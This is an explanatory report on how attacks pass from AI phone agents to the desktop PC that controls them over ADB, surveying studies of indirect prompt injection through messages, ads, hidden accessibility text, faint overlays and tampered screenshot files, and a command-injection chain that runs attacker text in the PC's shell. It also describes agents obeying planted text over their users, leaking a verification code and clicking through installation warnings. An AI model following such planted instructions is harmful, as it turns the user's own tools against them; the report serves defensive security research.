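# How an attack can pass from a phone agent to a desktop computer

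## Phone agents, desktop agents and the links between them

A phone agent is software in which an AI model reads a phone's screen and taps, types and opens apps to complete a task for its user. A desktop agent does the same kind of work on a computer, using files, apps, a browser or a command line. Some systems connect the two, and each connection could allow text that an attacker has planted on the phone to trigger commands on the computer. Such an attack could begin during an ordinary task, such as when a user asks a phone agent to open WeChat, a messaging app, and send a message to Alice.

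### The loop that sends the message

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop followed by phone agents that run on a PC and control an Android phone. The user types a request into the agent's program on the controlling PC, which sends the agent's actions to the phone. The program requests a screenshot, and the phone captures its display and returns the image. The program then draws boxes and numbers over the buttons and text fields. It sends the marked image, the request and a history of earlier actions to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images as well as text and often runs on a remote service.

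The model replies with a structured decision, such as tapping element 3 or entering "hello". The program translates this decision into a command for the phone to execute, then requests a new screenshot. Messaging Alice might take five rounds: open WeChat, open her conversation, select the text field, enter the words, and press send. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete, an error stops it, or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

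Most of this was already in place in December 2023, when *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) described an agent built at Tencent around GPT-4. Its program gave the model a screenshot and a file listing the elements on the screen, and the model could tap, press and hold, swipe, enter text, go back or exit. On 45 tasks in nine apps, GPT-4 succeeded 2.2% of the time when it had to give exact screen coordinates and 48.9% of the time when it could name a numbered element instead. After each action the model also summarised what it had done, and the program put the summary into the next prompt. An attacker's sentence could therefore carry over into later prompts after the screen that displayed it was gone, though this is an inference from the design and the Tencent team did not measure it.

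The same team argued that working through taps and swipes improves security and privacy, because the agent needs no deep integration with the phone's system. That is fair for the phone's system, but the model still receives the user's request together with whatever is on the screen, and the text it writes for Alice still passes through the controlling PC before reaching the phone.

### How the computer commands the phone

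The usual link between the two machines is the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that lets a computer control an Android phone. Google's Android Developers page *Android Debug Bridge (adb)* divides it into three parts: a client on the computer that sends commands, a background server on the same computer that manages the connections, and a small program on the phone that executes the commands. Through ADB, a computer can install apps, copy files in either direction and open a shell on the phone. A shell reads a line of text and runs it as operating-system commands.

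Android hides the developer options by default. To use ADB over a cable, the phone's owner must find them, switch on USB debugging and, since Android 4.2.2, unlock the phone and accept the computer's cryptographic key. Phone agents make this developer procedure part of ordinary installation. The setup instructions for Z.ai's *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, a phone agent that supports more than 50 apps, include enabling developer mode and USB debugging and installing a special keyboard app. The approval dialog protects the phone from an unknown computer, but it doesn't protect the computer from what the phone sends back. This presumably mattered little when the user was a developer testing an app.

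The PC has its own shell. If the agent's program gives that shell an ADB command as a single line of text, and the line contains a shell command for the phone, two shells read it, first the one on the PC and then the one on the phone. According to Android Developers, such text should be put in quotation marks twice for this reason. If the program does not handle the text correctly, characters with a special meaning to a shell can take effect on the PC, although the programmer intended the whole line for the phone. This flaw, in which a shell runs text meant as data, is called command injection. A program can avoid it on the PC by starting ADB directly, without the PC's shell, and passing the message as a separate argument.

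### What Android separates and a traditional desktop does not

Without an agent, a hostile app on the phone has few ways to interfere with the message to Alice, and fewer to reach the PC. The Android app sandbox gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. An app cannot read another app's private data, or dial a number without permission. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel to break out of the sandbox on a properly configured phone. Because no single protection is invulnerable, Google has added others over the years, including a filter in Android 8.0 on the requests that apps may make of the kernel. ADB carries commands over the cable from the computer to the phone, and nothing in its ordinary design lets an app on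 the phone send commands to the computer.

*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), written largely by Google engineers, sets out the rule that Android does not treat an app as fully authorised to act for the user. A traditional desktop, by contrast, runs programs with the permissions of whoever has logged in, so malicious code can often encrypt that user's files or steal the browser's login tokens without breaking through a security boundary.

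A desktop agent starts from that position unless its maker or its user confines it. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines such agents broadly enough to include phone agents, as systems that process screenshots, call other programs or command-line tools, and type, click and scroll. The practical difference is that a desktop agent can have access to the user's documents, logged-in browser sessions and a command line, none of which a sandboxed phone app can reach on the computer.

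The phone agent also complicates the separation between apps on the phone itself. Mayrhofer and colleagues list reading content from other apps' screens and injecting input into them as two threats from untrusted apps. A phone agent does both at its user's request. It can read a sentence that one app displays and type it into another. The sandbox still separates the apps' processes and permissions, but it doesn't stop the agent from carrying text between them, because no app has opened another app's files.

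### Three ways to link the machines

In the Alice example, a PC controls the phone. All five open-source frameworks that Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested work this way. A desktop assistant can do the same through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to an AI model. The agent's program already runs on the PC and fetches the text on the phone's screen once in every round of the loop, so an attacker who controls that text does not need to find a connection to the PC.

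In a personal-assistant system such as OpenClaw, a central program called the gateway runs the agent and connects the phone and other devices to it. The phone pairs with the gateway as a node, which supplies data and carries out a limited set of functions. The phone's credential permits a set of actions called its scope. The danger in such a system depends on how the gateway treats what the phone sends. A notification or a photograph might enter the agent's prompt as information, while a request under the phone's credential might trigger an action without the attacker having to fool any model.

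In the remaining arrangement, the phone sends tasks to a desktop agent, as in Anthropic's Dispatch for Claude. The user writes a request on the phone, and the desktop agent carries it out with the files and apps available on the computer. This does not require a phone agent. Because the desktop agent takes instructions from the phone, an attacker would gain most by inserting text into that channel or into something the desktop agent opens while working on a genuine request. These risks, like those just described for a gateway, are inferences from the design.

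### Why a model may follow text that it was only meant to read

All three arrangements can expose a model to text from strangers. When the agent opens the conversation with Alice, her earlier messages are on the screen, and anyone else who can message the user can put text on the screen in the same way. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

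His title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker enters text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In December 2025 he argued that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between an instruction and a document. He thought it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

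Developers try to separate instructions from information by labelling each piece of text with its role, such as user or tool output, and training models to obey user text and treat tool output as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well those labels work inside four open models. They trained classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a passage. When they labelled text in the style of a user as tool output, the probes still rated it as user text with a probability of 76% to 88%, and as tool output with at most 20%. The models evidently represent who is speaking, which is a little more than David C's account allows, but they infer it mostly from how the text sounds, which an attacker controls.

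Even so, models usually resist ordinary injections. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise and hid in it an order to upload a secret file. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model but one, which had a 26% success rate. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rates rose to between 56% and 70%. They conclude that models resist familiar attacks because they learned the patterns in training, and that new phrasing can get past this defence. The explanation fits a further test of 1,000 attempts with varied framing, in which the success rate rose from 2% for the injections that the probes rated least like user text to 70% for those rated most like it. The probe results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the largest current models behave the same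 way internally.

### Hops

An attack that starts on a phone screen and ends in a command on a computer usually has to pass through several programs. A hop is a step in which text supplied by the attacker gains influence over another program, agent or device. The kinds of hop differ in why the receiver acts on the text.

In command injection, a shell runs a command contained in the text it receives, and no model has to be persuaded at that step. Zhang, Xie and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind end to end against AppAgent, using the task of sending Alice a message. A malicious app, which the attack assumed the user had already installed, altered what the agent saw. The model then chose the attacker's text instead of the user's, and the PC's shell ran part of that text. The researchers' command only wrote the name of the current folder to a file, to prove that it had run.

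A program may also act on a message because it accepts it as an authorised request, for example when the message comes from a paired phone or carries a valid credential. The receiver can check the credential but can't tell who wrote the message. Security engineers call a component a "confused deputy" when it uses its privileges to make a request on behalf of an attacker who lacks them. A gateway and a desktop agent that takes tasks from a phone must both accept some requests this way to be useful. An attacker could exploit this design, but showing that a particular product is vulnerable requires testing it.

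An attack could also pass between agents as text. A phone agent might copy a planted instruction into a report, and a desktop agent that reads the report might treat the instruction as part of its task. The experiments by Ye and colleagues measured one step of this, from a web page to a single agent with shell access. They did not measure whether an instruction survives being passed from one agent to another, since the first might paraphrase, shorten or omit it.

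Every hop depends on three conditions. The attacker's text must reach the program or agent that will relay it, that program or agent must pass it on in a form that still has an effect, and the receiver must have the authority to carry out the instructions in the text. In the Alice case, the text reaches the agent's program in a screenshot. The model selects it as the message, and the program passes it on by building it into a command line. The PC's shell has the authority to carry out the command because it runs with the permissions of the user's account.

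If any one of these is missing, the hop fails, though the attacker may still do damage earlier in the chain. For instance, if the program gives ADB the message as a separate argument, the PC runs nothing, but Alice may still receive a strange message. Authority largely determines how bad a successful hop can be. David C advises designers to assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He also cites a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent an agent with a stranger's message on the screen from doing anything on the PC, since the stranger has no privileges there. That would be hard to reconcile with a phone agent that has to read Alice's last message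 before it answers.

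## How a phone agent comes to follow an attacker's text

Most attacks that end on a computer begin with an indirect prompt injection on the phone. Since 2025, researchers have tested this first step on more than a dozen phone agents, with success rates from under 10% to over 90%. The rates vary partly because the agents and attacks differ, and partly because the studies define success differently.

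### Reading, planning and acting

An attacker's text can fail at three points. It may never enter the model's input, for example because the agent took another route through the app. The model may read it but carry on with the user's task. Or the model may start following the instruction and then get lost before completing it.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts*, scored these stages separately. An agent had noticed the text if it appeared in the agent's input, and had attempted the attack if its written plan contained a harmful step. It had executed the attack only if it finished everything the attacker wanted. They tested eight agents, on models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, against eight attacks, and repeated each attack ten times. (The paper gives the total as 1,880 runs in one place and as more than 2,000 in another.)

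In one attack, the user asked the agent to reply to unread WhatsApp messages. One message told the agent to find a verification code among the phone's text messages and send it back. The agent M3A read the message in all ten runs and planned to obey it in seven. It never sent the code, typically finding it but failing to forward it. How vulnerable M3A appears therefore depends on whether a study counts plans or completed attacks. Mobile-Agent-E, which divides the work among several cooperating agents, sent the code in nine of ten runs. Du and colleagues attribute M3A's failures to difficulty with long tasks and cluttered screens, so a more capable agent would not be protected by them.

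The gap between planning and acting can be much wider. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical and Stealthy Touch-Guided Jailbreak Attacks on Deployed Mobile Vision-Language Agents*, tried 40 planted prompts on Mobile-Agent-E with six models. They checked by hand whether each prompt entered the agent's plan and whether the agent then carried it out. With GPT-4o, the prompts entered the plan in 82.5% of cases and the agent completed the action in 75%. With Qwen-VL-Max, the figures were 95% and 5%, so it was much less dangerous than GPT-4o even though the prompts entered its plan more often.

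A model can also look resistant because it overlooks the text. When Du and colleagues ran M3A on four models, the GPT-4.1 version clicked a malicious advertisement in eight of ten runs and the Gemini 1.5 Pro version in none. They then put a harmless on-screen reminder to follow the user's instruction, and Gemini's reasoning didn't take that into account either. They concluded that the model had failed to reason about the text on the screen at all.

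Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GhostEI-Bench*, tried to remove such cases from the score. They ran seven models inside an agent called Mobile-Agent-v2 on 110 cases, and another model judged the outcomes. Their vulnerability rate is the percentage of cases in which the attack fully or partially succeeded, excluding cases in which the agent failed through its own incompetence. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 16.4% (12 of 73 cases), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest, 55.1%.

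These rates also include tests other than injection. In 24 of the cases the user typed a harmful request, and another 11 tested how the agent handled sensitive information already on the phone. In the other 75, a deceptive window or text message appeared on the screen during the task, and these attacks succeeded most often.

All three studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their percentages are out of date. Readers still need the distinction between the stages to interpret newer results. It could also matter when an attack continues to a computer, because a desktop agent might carry out a plan that the phone agent only reported, though none of these studies tested that.

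### What the attacker must already control

Messages and emails require the least from an attacker, who only has to know the user's phone number or email address. A message usually triggers a notification, so the attacker's text can appear on the screen even while the agent is using another app. However, the notification banner disappears quickly and has little room for text.

To attack through an advertisement, the attacker has to get a malicious advertising component into an app, according to Du and colleagues. To attack through a web page that opens inside an app, they have to control part of the page, such as an embedded frame.

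An overlay, a window that one app draws on top of another, is harder to set up because the attacker needs an app on the phone with permission to draw over other apps, which Android does not grant by default. Chen and colleagues drew theirs with a helper app they had installed on a simulated phone. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) left overlays out of their tests in *Mobile Probe* for this reason and used fake dialogs instead, which a malicious app can show inside its own window without special permission. For the fake dialogs to appear, the user must have installed the attacker's altered copy of a real app, perhaps because it promised to remove ads.

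Du and colleagues compared six ways for an attacker's text to reach the agent, using a single task. The user asked for a note, and text that appeared during the task told the agent to do something else. Each row below covers 80 runs, ten with each of the eight agents.

| Way in | What the attacker must control | Read the text | Planned to obey | Completed the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen advertisement during the task | Advertising code in the app | 78 | 75 | 75 |
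| Banner advertisement | Advertising code in the app | 79 | 54 | 52 |
| Advertisement as the app opens | Advertising code in the app | 80 | 26 | 25 |
| Web page inside the app | Part of the page | 77 | 54 | 50 |
| Email | Knowledge of the user's address | 68 | 14 | 10 |
| WhatsApp message | Knowledge of the user's number | 76 | 14 | 9 |

The entry points that were easiest to use were also the least effective. All nine completed WhatsApp attacks were against Mobile-Agent-E, and most of the other agents read the message and went on writing the note. But in this attack, the message only interrupted the agent's task. M3A planned to obey it in one run out of ten, compared with seven in the verification-code attack, where the user's own request had led the agent to open WhatsApp. The comparison is rough because the two messages asked for different things.

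*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that supports the same conclusion. In every attack but one, described below, the attacker tried to make the agent open the phone's settings, look up the build number and include it in its answer. The researchers ran two phone agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on physical phones connected to a PC through ADB. They ran each agent with two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and Qwen3.6 with 35 billion. The August 2026 study had 420 trials, five for each combination of attack, model and configuration.

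The attack succeeded in 95% of trials with Gemma and 60% with Qwen when MobileRun had to summarise a web page whose terms and conditions contained the instruction. The success rates were 50% and 5% for an overlay from an unrelated app, and 85% and 65% for an instruction in the notes field of a contact named "Mom", whose details the user had asked for.

It seems that planted text works best when the user's task requires the agent to read it. Full-screen advertisements are an exception, but the agent had to get past them to continue, and the attack needed only a tap. This makes the Alice example more worrying, because the agent has to read the conversation to do its task.

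Some of the August results are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. In one case, a trial counted as a success if the build number appeared in the agent's answer or logs, which the user could see but the attacker could not. In another, the instruction was an extra item on a grocery list that the user had asked the agent to summarise, and an agent that looked up the item was arguably trying to be thorough. Deivasigamani and colleagues also note that traces of earlier runs, such as a settings page left open, may have made later attacks easier.

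An attacker can also gain more access to the phone during an attack. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, an advertisement led the agent to a download page for an app from outside Google's store. Mobile-Agent-E clicked through the browser's warning that the file might be harmful, accepted Android's installation prompt and completed the installation in at least eight runs out of ten. An attacker who began with an advertisement would then have an app on the phone, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues had to assume for their attack on the PC. Neither team combined the two steps in one attack.

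### Text that the user does not see

Many phone agents rely more on the accessibility tree than on screenshots. The tree is a text description of the screen that Android provides to assistive software such as screen readers. It lists buttons, fields and their labels, and an agent can process it more reliably and with less computation than an image. The tree also includes content from web pages, calendar entries and contacts, so an attacker who can write to any of these can get text to the agent. An attacker who controls an app can also add text to the tree that the app never displays.

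Deivasigamani and colleagues built an app that did this. The user asked for a summary of the screen, and a hidden instruction told the agent to look up the build number. The attack succeeded in 95% of MobileRun's trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. With Qwen, it succeeded in only two trials out of five against Mobile-Use, which passes the work through a longer series of specialised agents. However, the agent took at least one step the user had not authorised in four out of five.

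Screenshots did not reliably prevent the attack, even though the hidden text does not appear in them. In MobileRun's ten trials with Gemma and screenshots, the attack succeeded every time. The agent had both the tree and the screenshot but evidently did not treat the difference between them as a warning. Across all the attacks, screenshots lowered the success rate in some configurations and slightly raised it in another. The researchers suggest an explicit comparison of the tree with the image but did not test one.

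They also measured each stage separately, and added one between planning and completion, the first unauthorised action. For Mobile-Use with Qwen, the safest combination, the model adopted the attacker's instruction in 32.5% of trials, acted on it in 27.5% and completed it in 15%. For MobileRun with Gemma, the figures were 92%, 89% and 82%. The Mobile-Use agent began to act on the attacker's instruction nearly twice as often as it finished, which the completion rate alone does not show.

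MobileRun can store written guides to particular apps, which its planning model consults. In that study's most reliable attack, the researchers planted an unauthorised task in a guide rather than on the screen, and all 20 trials succeeded. An attacker would need a way to change the guide, which is far harder than sending a message.

Ding and colleagues hid their text differently, in apps that displayed it in plain view but only while an agent was using them. Android reports different pressure and contact area for taps sent through ADB than for finger touches, and an app can read both values. The three test apps, for messaging, notes and smart-home control, distinguished agents from people without error. A user who tried such an app by hand would therefore find nothing wrong with it. The attacker has to control the app, for instance by distributing an altered version of a popular one. The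 method might also fail against an agent that produced realistic touches.

Their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show why refusing harmful requests protects an agent only partly. The model included openly harmful instructions in its plan in 8% of cases and innocent-looking ones in 81%. An instruction to open a file or forward a message could easily belong to a genuine task, and an attacker may need nothing more to reach a computer. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also hid text and altered screenshots as part of their attack on the controlling PC.

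### Attackers who can rehearse

Most of these experiments placed fixed text at a fixed point in a task. Jin and colleagues argue that such tests underestimate the risk, because an agent that takes another route never sees the text and is counted as safe. When a security researcher chose the places by hand, the three agents they tested missed the planted text in 12% to 23% of cases. Their testing system, MobileProbe, first ran each agent through the task without an attack, then chose a place for the text on the route the agent had taken. This reduced misses to between 4% and 6%.

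The wording made a much larger difference. MobileProbe generated several versions of the text, tested the most promising ones on the agent and rewrote them based on how it responded, with up to 15 live attempts per task. The benchmark has 83 cases in 12 apps. In 44 of them the attack used text in messages, posts or product pages, and in the other 39 it used fake dialogs. Three agents each ran every case three times. Two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of them with a smaller model to locate buttons, and the third was GUI-Owl, an 8-billion-parameter model that can run on a phone.

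Attack templates from earlier benchmarks succeeded in 7% and 8% of cases against the two Gemini agents and in 34.5% against GUI-Owl. MobileProbe succeeded in 85% to 86% of cases against all three. When the researchers removed the rewriting step, its success rate against Gemini fell from 85% to 28.5%. A model that resists standard attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who can test and revise attacks on it. This agrees with what Ye and colleagues found about familiar and unfamiliar phrasing.

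An attacker could test text this way on their own copy of an agent and then send the finished version without access to the victim's phone. But they would have to guess the victim's task, which Jin and colleagues knew in advance. MobileProbe found a successful text within its 15 attempts in 85% of cases, but the chance that one message works on a stranger's phone could be much lower.

The definition of success is also looser than in Du and colleagues' study. An attack using a fake dialog succeeded if the agent tapped "Accept", whatever the dialog proposed. For planted text, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction, for example by sending the data or changing the file. If the agent had followed the instruction but wasn't capable enough to finish, a model could also judge the run, so the measure does not clearly separate planning an action from carrying it out. In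 some cases the attacker's aim was to make the user's task fail, and the agents already failed 43% to 74% of tasks without any attack. However, attacks of this kind had the lowest success rates, so they do not explain the high total.

Users may have little chance of noticing an attack, because the agent often still finishes their task. The two Gemini agents did so in about two-thirds of successful attacks, excluding attacks meant to disrupt the task and tasks that the agents couldn't do in normal conditions.

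### Figures for newer models

None of these five studies tested the models that resist injection best according to developers' own reports. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results from July 2026 for attackers who had 15 attempts. They succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the test to the security firm Gray Swan. It also reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model.

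Attackers can reach browser agents through some of the same routes as phone agents. Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts, and says that it tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that combines techniques known to work. The improvement may well carry over to phones in part. But the gap between 2% for Opus 5 and 85% for MobileProbe, both within 15 attempts, could reflect a better model, an easier test or both. Separating these explanations would require running the same attacks on the same phone agent.

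Older figures from Anthropic, reported by VentureBeat, are a reason for caution. They cover Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A low rate in one setting is evidently a poor guide to the rate in another, and a phone agent works through a graphical interface all the time.

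Developers also differ in which injection tests they disclose. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI had published one for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google had published none. The comparison lists no test on a phone.

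## From the phone's screen to the PC that drives it

The experiments described so far ended on the phone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues continued to the controlling PC. In July 2026 they reported tests of five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Together these had more than 37,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2026. (Stars are bookmarks, so they show interest in a project but not how many people run it.)

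The team designed seven attacks and tried each one 20 times on every framework it applied to. They then chained three of them and demonstrated the full sequence against AppAgent. Nearly all their figures come from the separate tests, so there is much less evidence about how reliably the whole chain works than about its parts.

### What the attacker needs at the start

The attack works only if the user has installed a malicious app, the phone accepts commands from the PC through ADB, and the agent is in the middle of a task. The app can run in the background. The attacker cannot change Android, the agent's program or the model behind it, and does not need a rooted phone (one whose owner has unlocked full control of the operating system).

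Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who only install apps from a carefully vetted store face less risk. The attacks also require debugging to be on, but this protects users less because they have to turn on debugging to install the agent. The Hacker News, which interviewed first author Zidong Zhang, points out that anyone who follows Open-AutoGLM's setup instructions creates every condition for the measured attacks except the malicious app.

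Debugging over a network has its own risks. *CVE-2026-0073 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, describes an error in how a phone and a computer authenticate each other over wireless ADB. A nearby attacker could use it to run code on the phone without any action by the owner. Infosecurity Magazine's *THost9 Android RAT Pairs Packed Loader With ADB Worm* covers malware that scans for exposed ADB services and installs itself where it can log in. In a September 2026 analysis, Dark Atlas linked this malware to infections of phones and of Android systems running in software containers.

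Neither case involves a phone agent. An attacker who got in this way could presumably install the app that Zhang and colleagues assume, but nobody has reported this. Connecting the phone only by cable should avoid most of this extra risk.

The study's results apply to agents that a user installs on a PC and connects to an Android phone. The study did not cover iPhones or built-in assistants such as Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi.

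### The seven attacks

The researchers built all seven attacks into one app and ran it on two phones, a Google Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15. The PC was a laptop with Windows 11. They counted a different outcome as success for each attack.

| Attack | Permission the app needs | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text over the screen | Drawing over other apps | The model read a neutral sentence | 18 to 20 of 20 at 2% opacity, in six models |
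| Text hidden under rounded corners or camera cut-outs | Drawing over other apps | The agent recognised a short command | Worked on all five frameworks |
| Fake login page | Accessibility service | The agent entered credentials | 20 of 20 on all five |
| Altered screenshot file | Shared storage | The model read added text or recognised an icon | 19 or 20 of 20 on four, all but MobA |
| Intercepting text on its way to the keyboard | None | The app captured the sensitive text | 20 of 20 on Open-AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA |
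| Recording typed text | Accessibility service | The app captured the sensitive text | 20 of 20 on all five |
| Running a command on the PC | Depends on how the text is delivered | Calculator opened on the PC | 20 of 20 on four, all but Open-AutoGLM |

Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks. Three of the attacks steal information without needing to influence the model's instructions. In the login test, the user asked the agent to log in to WeChat, and the malicious app covered WeChat with a copy of its login page within 50 milliseconds of it opening. An accessibility service, which Android provides for tools such as screen readers, can also record everything the agent types, including passwords. The user has to switch such a service on, but a malicious app might persuade them to by posing as a useful tool.

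An app needs no permission to intercept the text that some agents type, because these agents send it to a special keyboard app as an Android broadcast, a message that any app can register to receive. Open-AutoGLM sends all its text this way. According to The Hacker News, MobA sends a whole message this way if it contains even one accented letter or emoji, while Mobile-Agent-v3 sends only the characters that ADB's ordinary typing command can't handle. The researchers' test message included such characters, so the perfect scores for those two frameworks don't apply to plain English messages.

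The attack displays its text at 2% opacity, which a person looking at the phone does not notice, according to Zhang and colleagues. The screenshot still records the text, and the model can read it. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it in all 20 trials, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 19 and AutoGLM-Phone in 18. The researchers took the limit of human vision from earlier research and did not test whether people noticed the text on these phones.

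The corners work similarly. A screenshot is rectangular even when the display has rounded corners, so it includes a few pixels that the user can't see. On the Pixel 4, this leaves room for a strip about 78 pixels wide near the top of one corner.

### How the chain reached the PC

To take a screenshot, AppAgent's program has the phone save the image as a file in shared storage, then uses ADB to copy the file to the PC. Between the two commands, another app with permission to write to shared storage can change the file. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, in which a program relies on something that may have changed since the program last controlled it.

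Zhang and colleagues measured this gap over 100 runs for each framework that had it. It lasted between 50 and 500 milliseconds and averaged about 210. AppAgent and Open-AutoGLM issue the two commands without a deliberate pause, but starting the second command still takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. Mobile-Agent-v3 waits half a second between them. An attacker can also predict the file names from the frameworks' published code, so a malicious app can be written to look for them.

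In the case study, the user asked AppAgent to open WeChat and send Alice a message. The malicious app first used a faint on-screen notice to tell the agent to wait a few seconds before the next screenshot. When the agent reached the conversation, the app altered the stored screenshot to include an instruction about what to type. This instruction did not appear on the phone's display, so the user could have watched the whole time without seeing it.

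The PC collected the altered image and sent it to the model, which returned the attacker's text as the message. AppAgent's program added this text to an ADB command and passed the whole line to the PC's shell, which ran part of the text as a separate command.

The model had to make only one mistake, and the action it took, typing a message, was one the user had asked for. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests might not refuse this one because it looks harmless, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most of the innocent-looking instructions in Ding and colleagues' tests. The attack can work even if the model has no information about the PC or the shell that receives the typed text.

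The PC received an image from the phone, and the agent's own program turned the model's reading of it into a command line. The command reached the PC's shell without involving a second agent, and no model could check it there. The attack would therefore have bypassed any confirmation prompts or other restrictions on a desktop agent running on the same computer.

The Hacker News notes that other researchers had already used overlays to steer AppAgent and Mobile-Agent in May 2025. The July study adds the route from the screen to the stored file and then to the PC.

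### Whether the agent has to wait

The researchers claim that the faint notice lengthened the gap from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, but this is hard to reconcile with the code they print. The gap lies between two commands that AppAgent's program issues one after the other, and the program calls the model only after it has the image. An instruction from the model to wait could delay the next round, but not the second command within a round.

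It is also unclear how the model would wait. The actions that Zhang and colleagues at Tencent gave AppAgent imitate taps, swipes and typing. According to AppAgent's setup instructions, the user sets the time between requests to the model in a configuration file.

A longer pause between rounds might still help the attacker, because AppAgent numbers its screenshots and a malicious app that has seen one can prepare for the next. But altering the file worked against AppAgent in 19 of 20 separate trials, and the description of those trials does not include a waiting notice. The chain probably does not depend on the notice, so an attacker could probably leave it out and would then no longer need permission to draw over other apps.

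### What the figures measure

The reading trials used the sentence "This is a line of text", which contains no instruction, and a model passed if it could extract the sentence from the screenshot. The tests of altered screenshots used the same sentence or a WeChat icon, and the test with rounded corners required only that the agent recognise the hidden command. These results show convincingly that the attacker's text reaches the model, but they do not measure how often such text would change the model's plan.

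Zhang and colleagues describe their methods as ways of delivering an instruction. They did not study how to optimise its wording, but they say an attacker could combine their methods with other research on wording.

The tests that opened Calculator come closer to measuring the whole attack, because a program started on the PC. However, the paper does not specify how the text reached the model in these trials. If the agent read the text from the screen and decided to type it, the perfect score also measures whether the agent obeyed it. Otherwise, the score covers only the last step, from the typed text to the PC's shell.

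The researchers report no success rate for the full chain. They present it as a case study of one attack that worked, which shows that the chain is possible but not how often it would succeed. Since reading, altering the file and running the command almost never failed in separate trials, the rate would presumably depend mostly on whether the model obeys, which varied widely in the studies of planted text on phones.

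Three of the four frameworks that ran the command used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Mobile-Agent-v3 used Qwen3-VL. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 were tested only on reading. A current model might well refuse to type text that appears in a conversation as an instruction, but nobody has tried the chain on one. The shell would behave the same way with any model.

Even the perfect scores leave some uncertainty. If an attack succeeds in 20 of 20 independent trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true success rate is the number *p* for which *p*²⁰ = 0.05, or about 86%. With 19 successes, it is about 78%. These bounds assume that the trials resemble the conditions a real attacker would face. Repeating one task on the same phones doesn't test the attack on other apps, languages or versions of Android. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point and describe their aim as showing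 that the attacks are feasible.

The only PC the researchers list ran Windows 11, and AppAgent's program uses the computer's default shell. But the punctuation mark they put before the second command in the case study has that function in Unix-style shells, not in the standard Windows one. On Windows, the phone's shell would probably have run the command, and the PC's shell would only have saved the output to a file. The researchers may have used another computer for the case study. Either way, the PC's shell acted on text from the phone, since it created the file. The Calculator trials are better evidence that an attacker can choose which program runs on the PC.

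### Whether the attack needs permissions, or an app

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim that a malicious app can run arbitrary commands on the PC "even without any privilege permissions". But the attack they describe used permission to draw over other apps and permission to write to shared storage, which on recent versions of Android means permission to manage all files. In their introduction they mention only the storage permission, which would be enough if the attack doesn't need the waiting step.

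The only attack in the study that needs no permission is the interception of keyboard text, and it can't run anything. The claim in the abstract may mean that the attacker needs no root access, which is the wording in the conclusion. In that sense it is correct, but someone who read only the abstract would think the attack easier than it is, because a user who checks the permissions of a supposed torch or wallpaper app might notice that it asks to manage every file.

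They also propose a version that requires no malicious app. An attacker would hide an instruction in a picture and send the picture through a messaging app. The attacker would encode the instruction in small changes of colour, which people notice less than changes in brightness. An agent that took a screenshot of the conversation would capture the hidden text.

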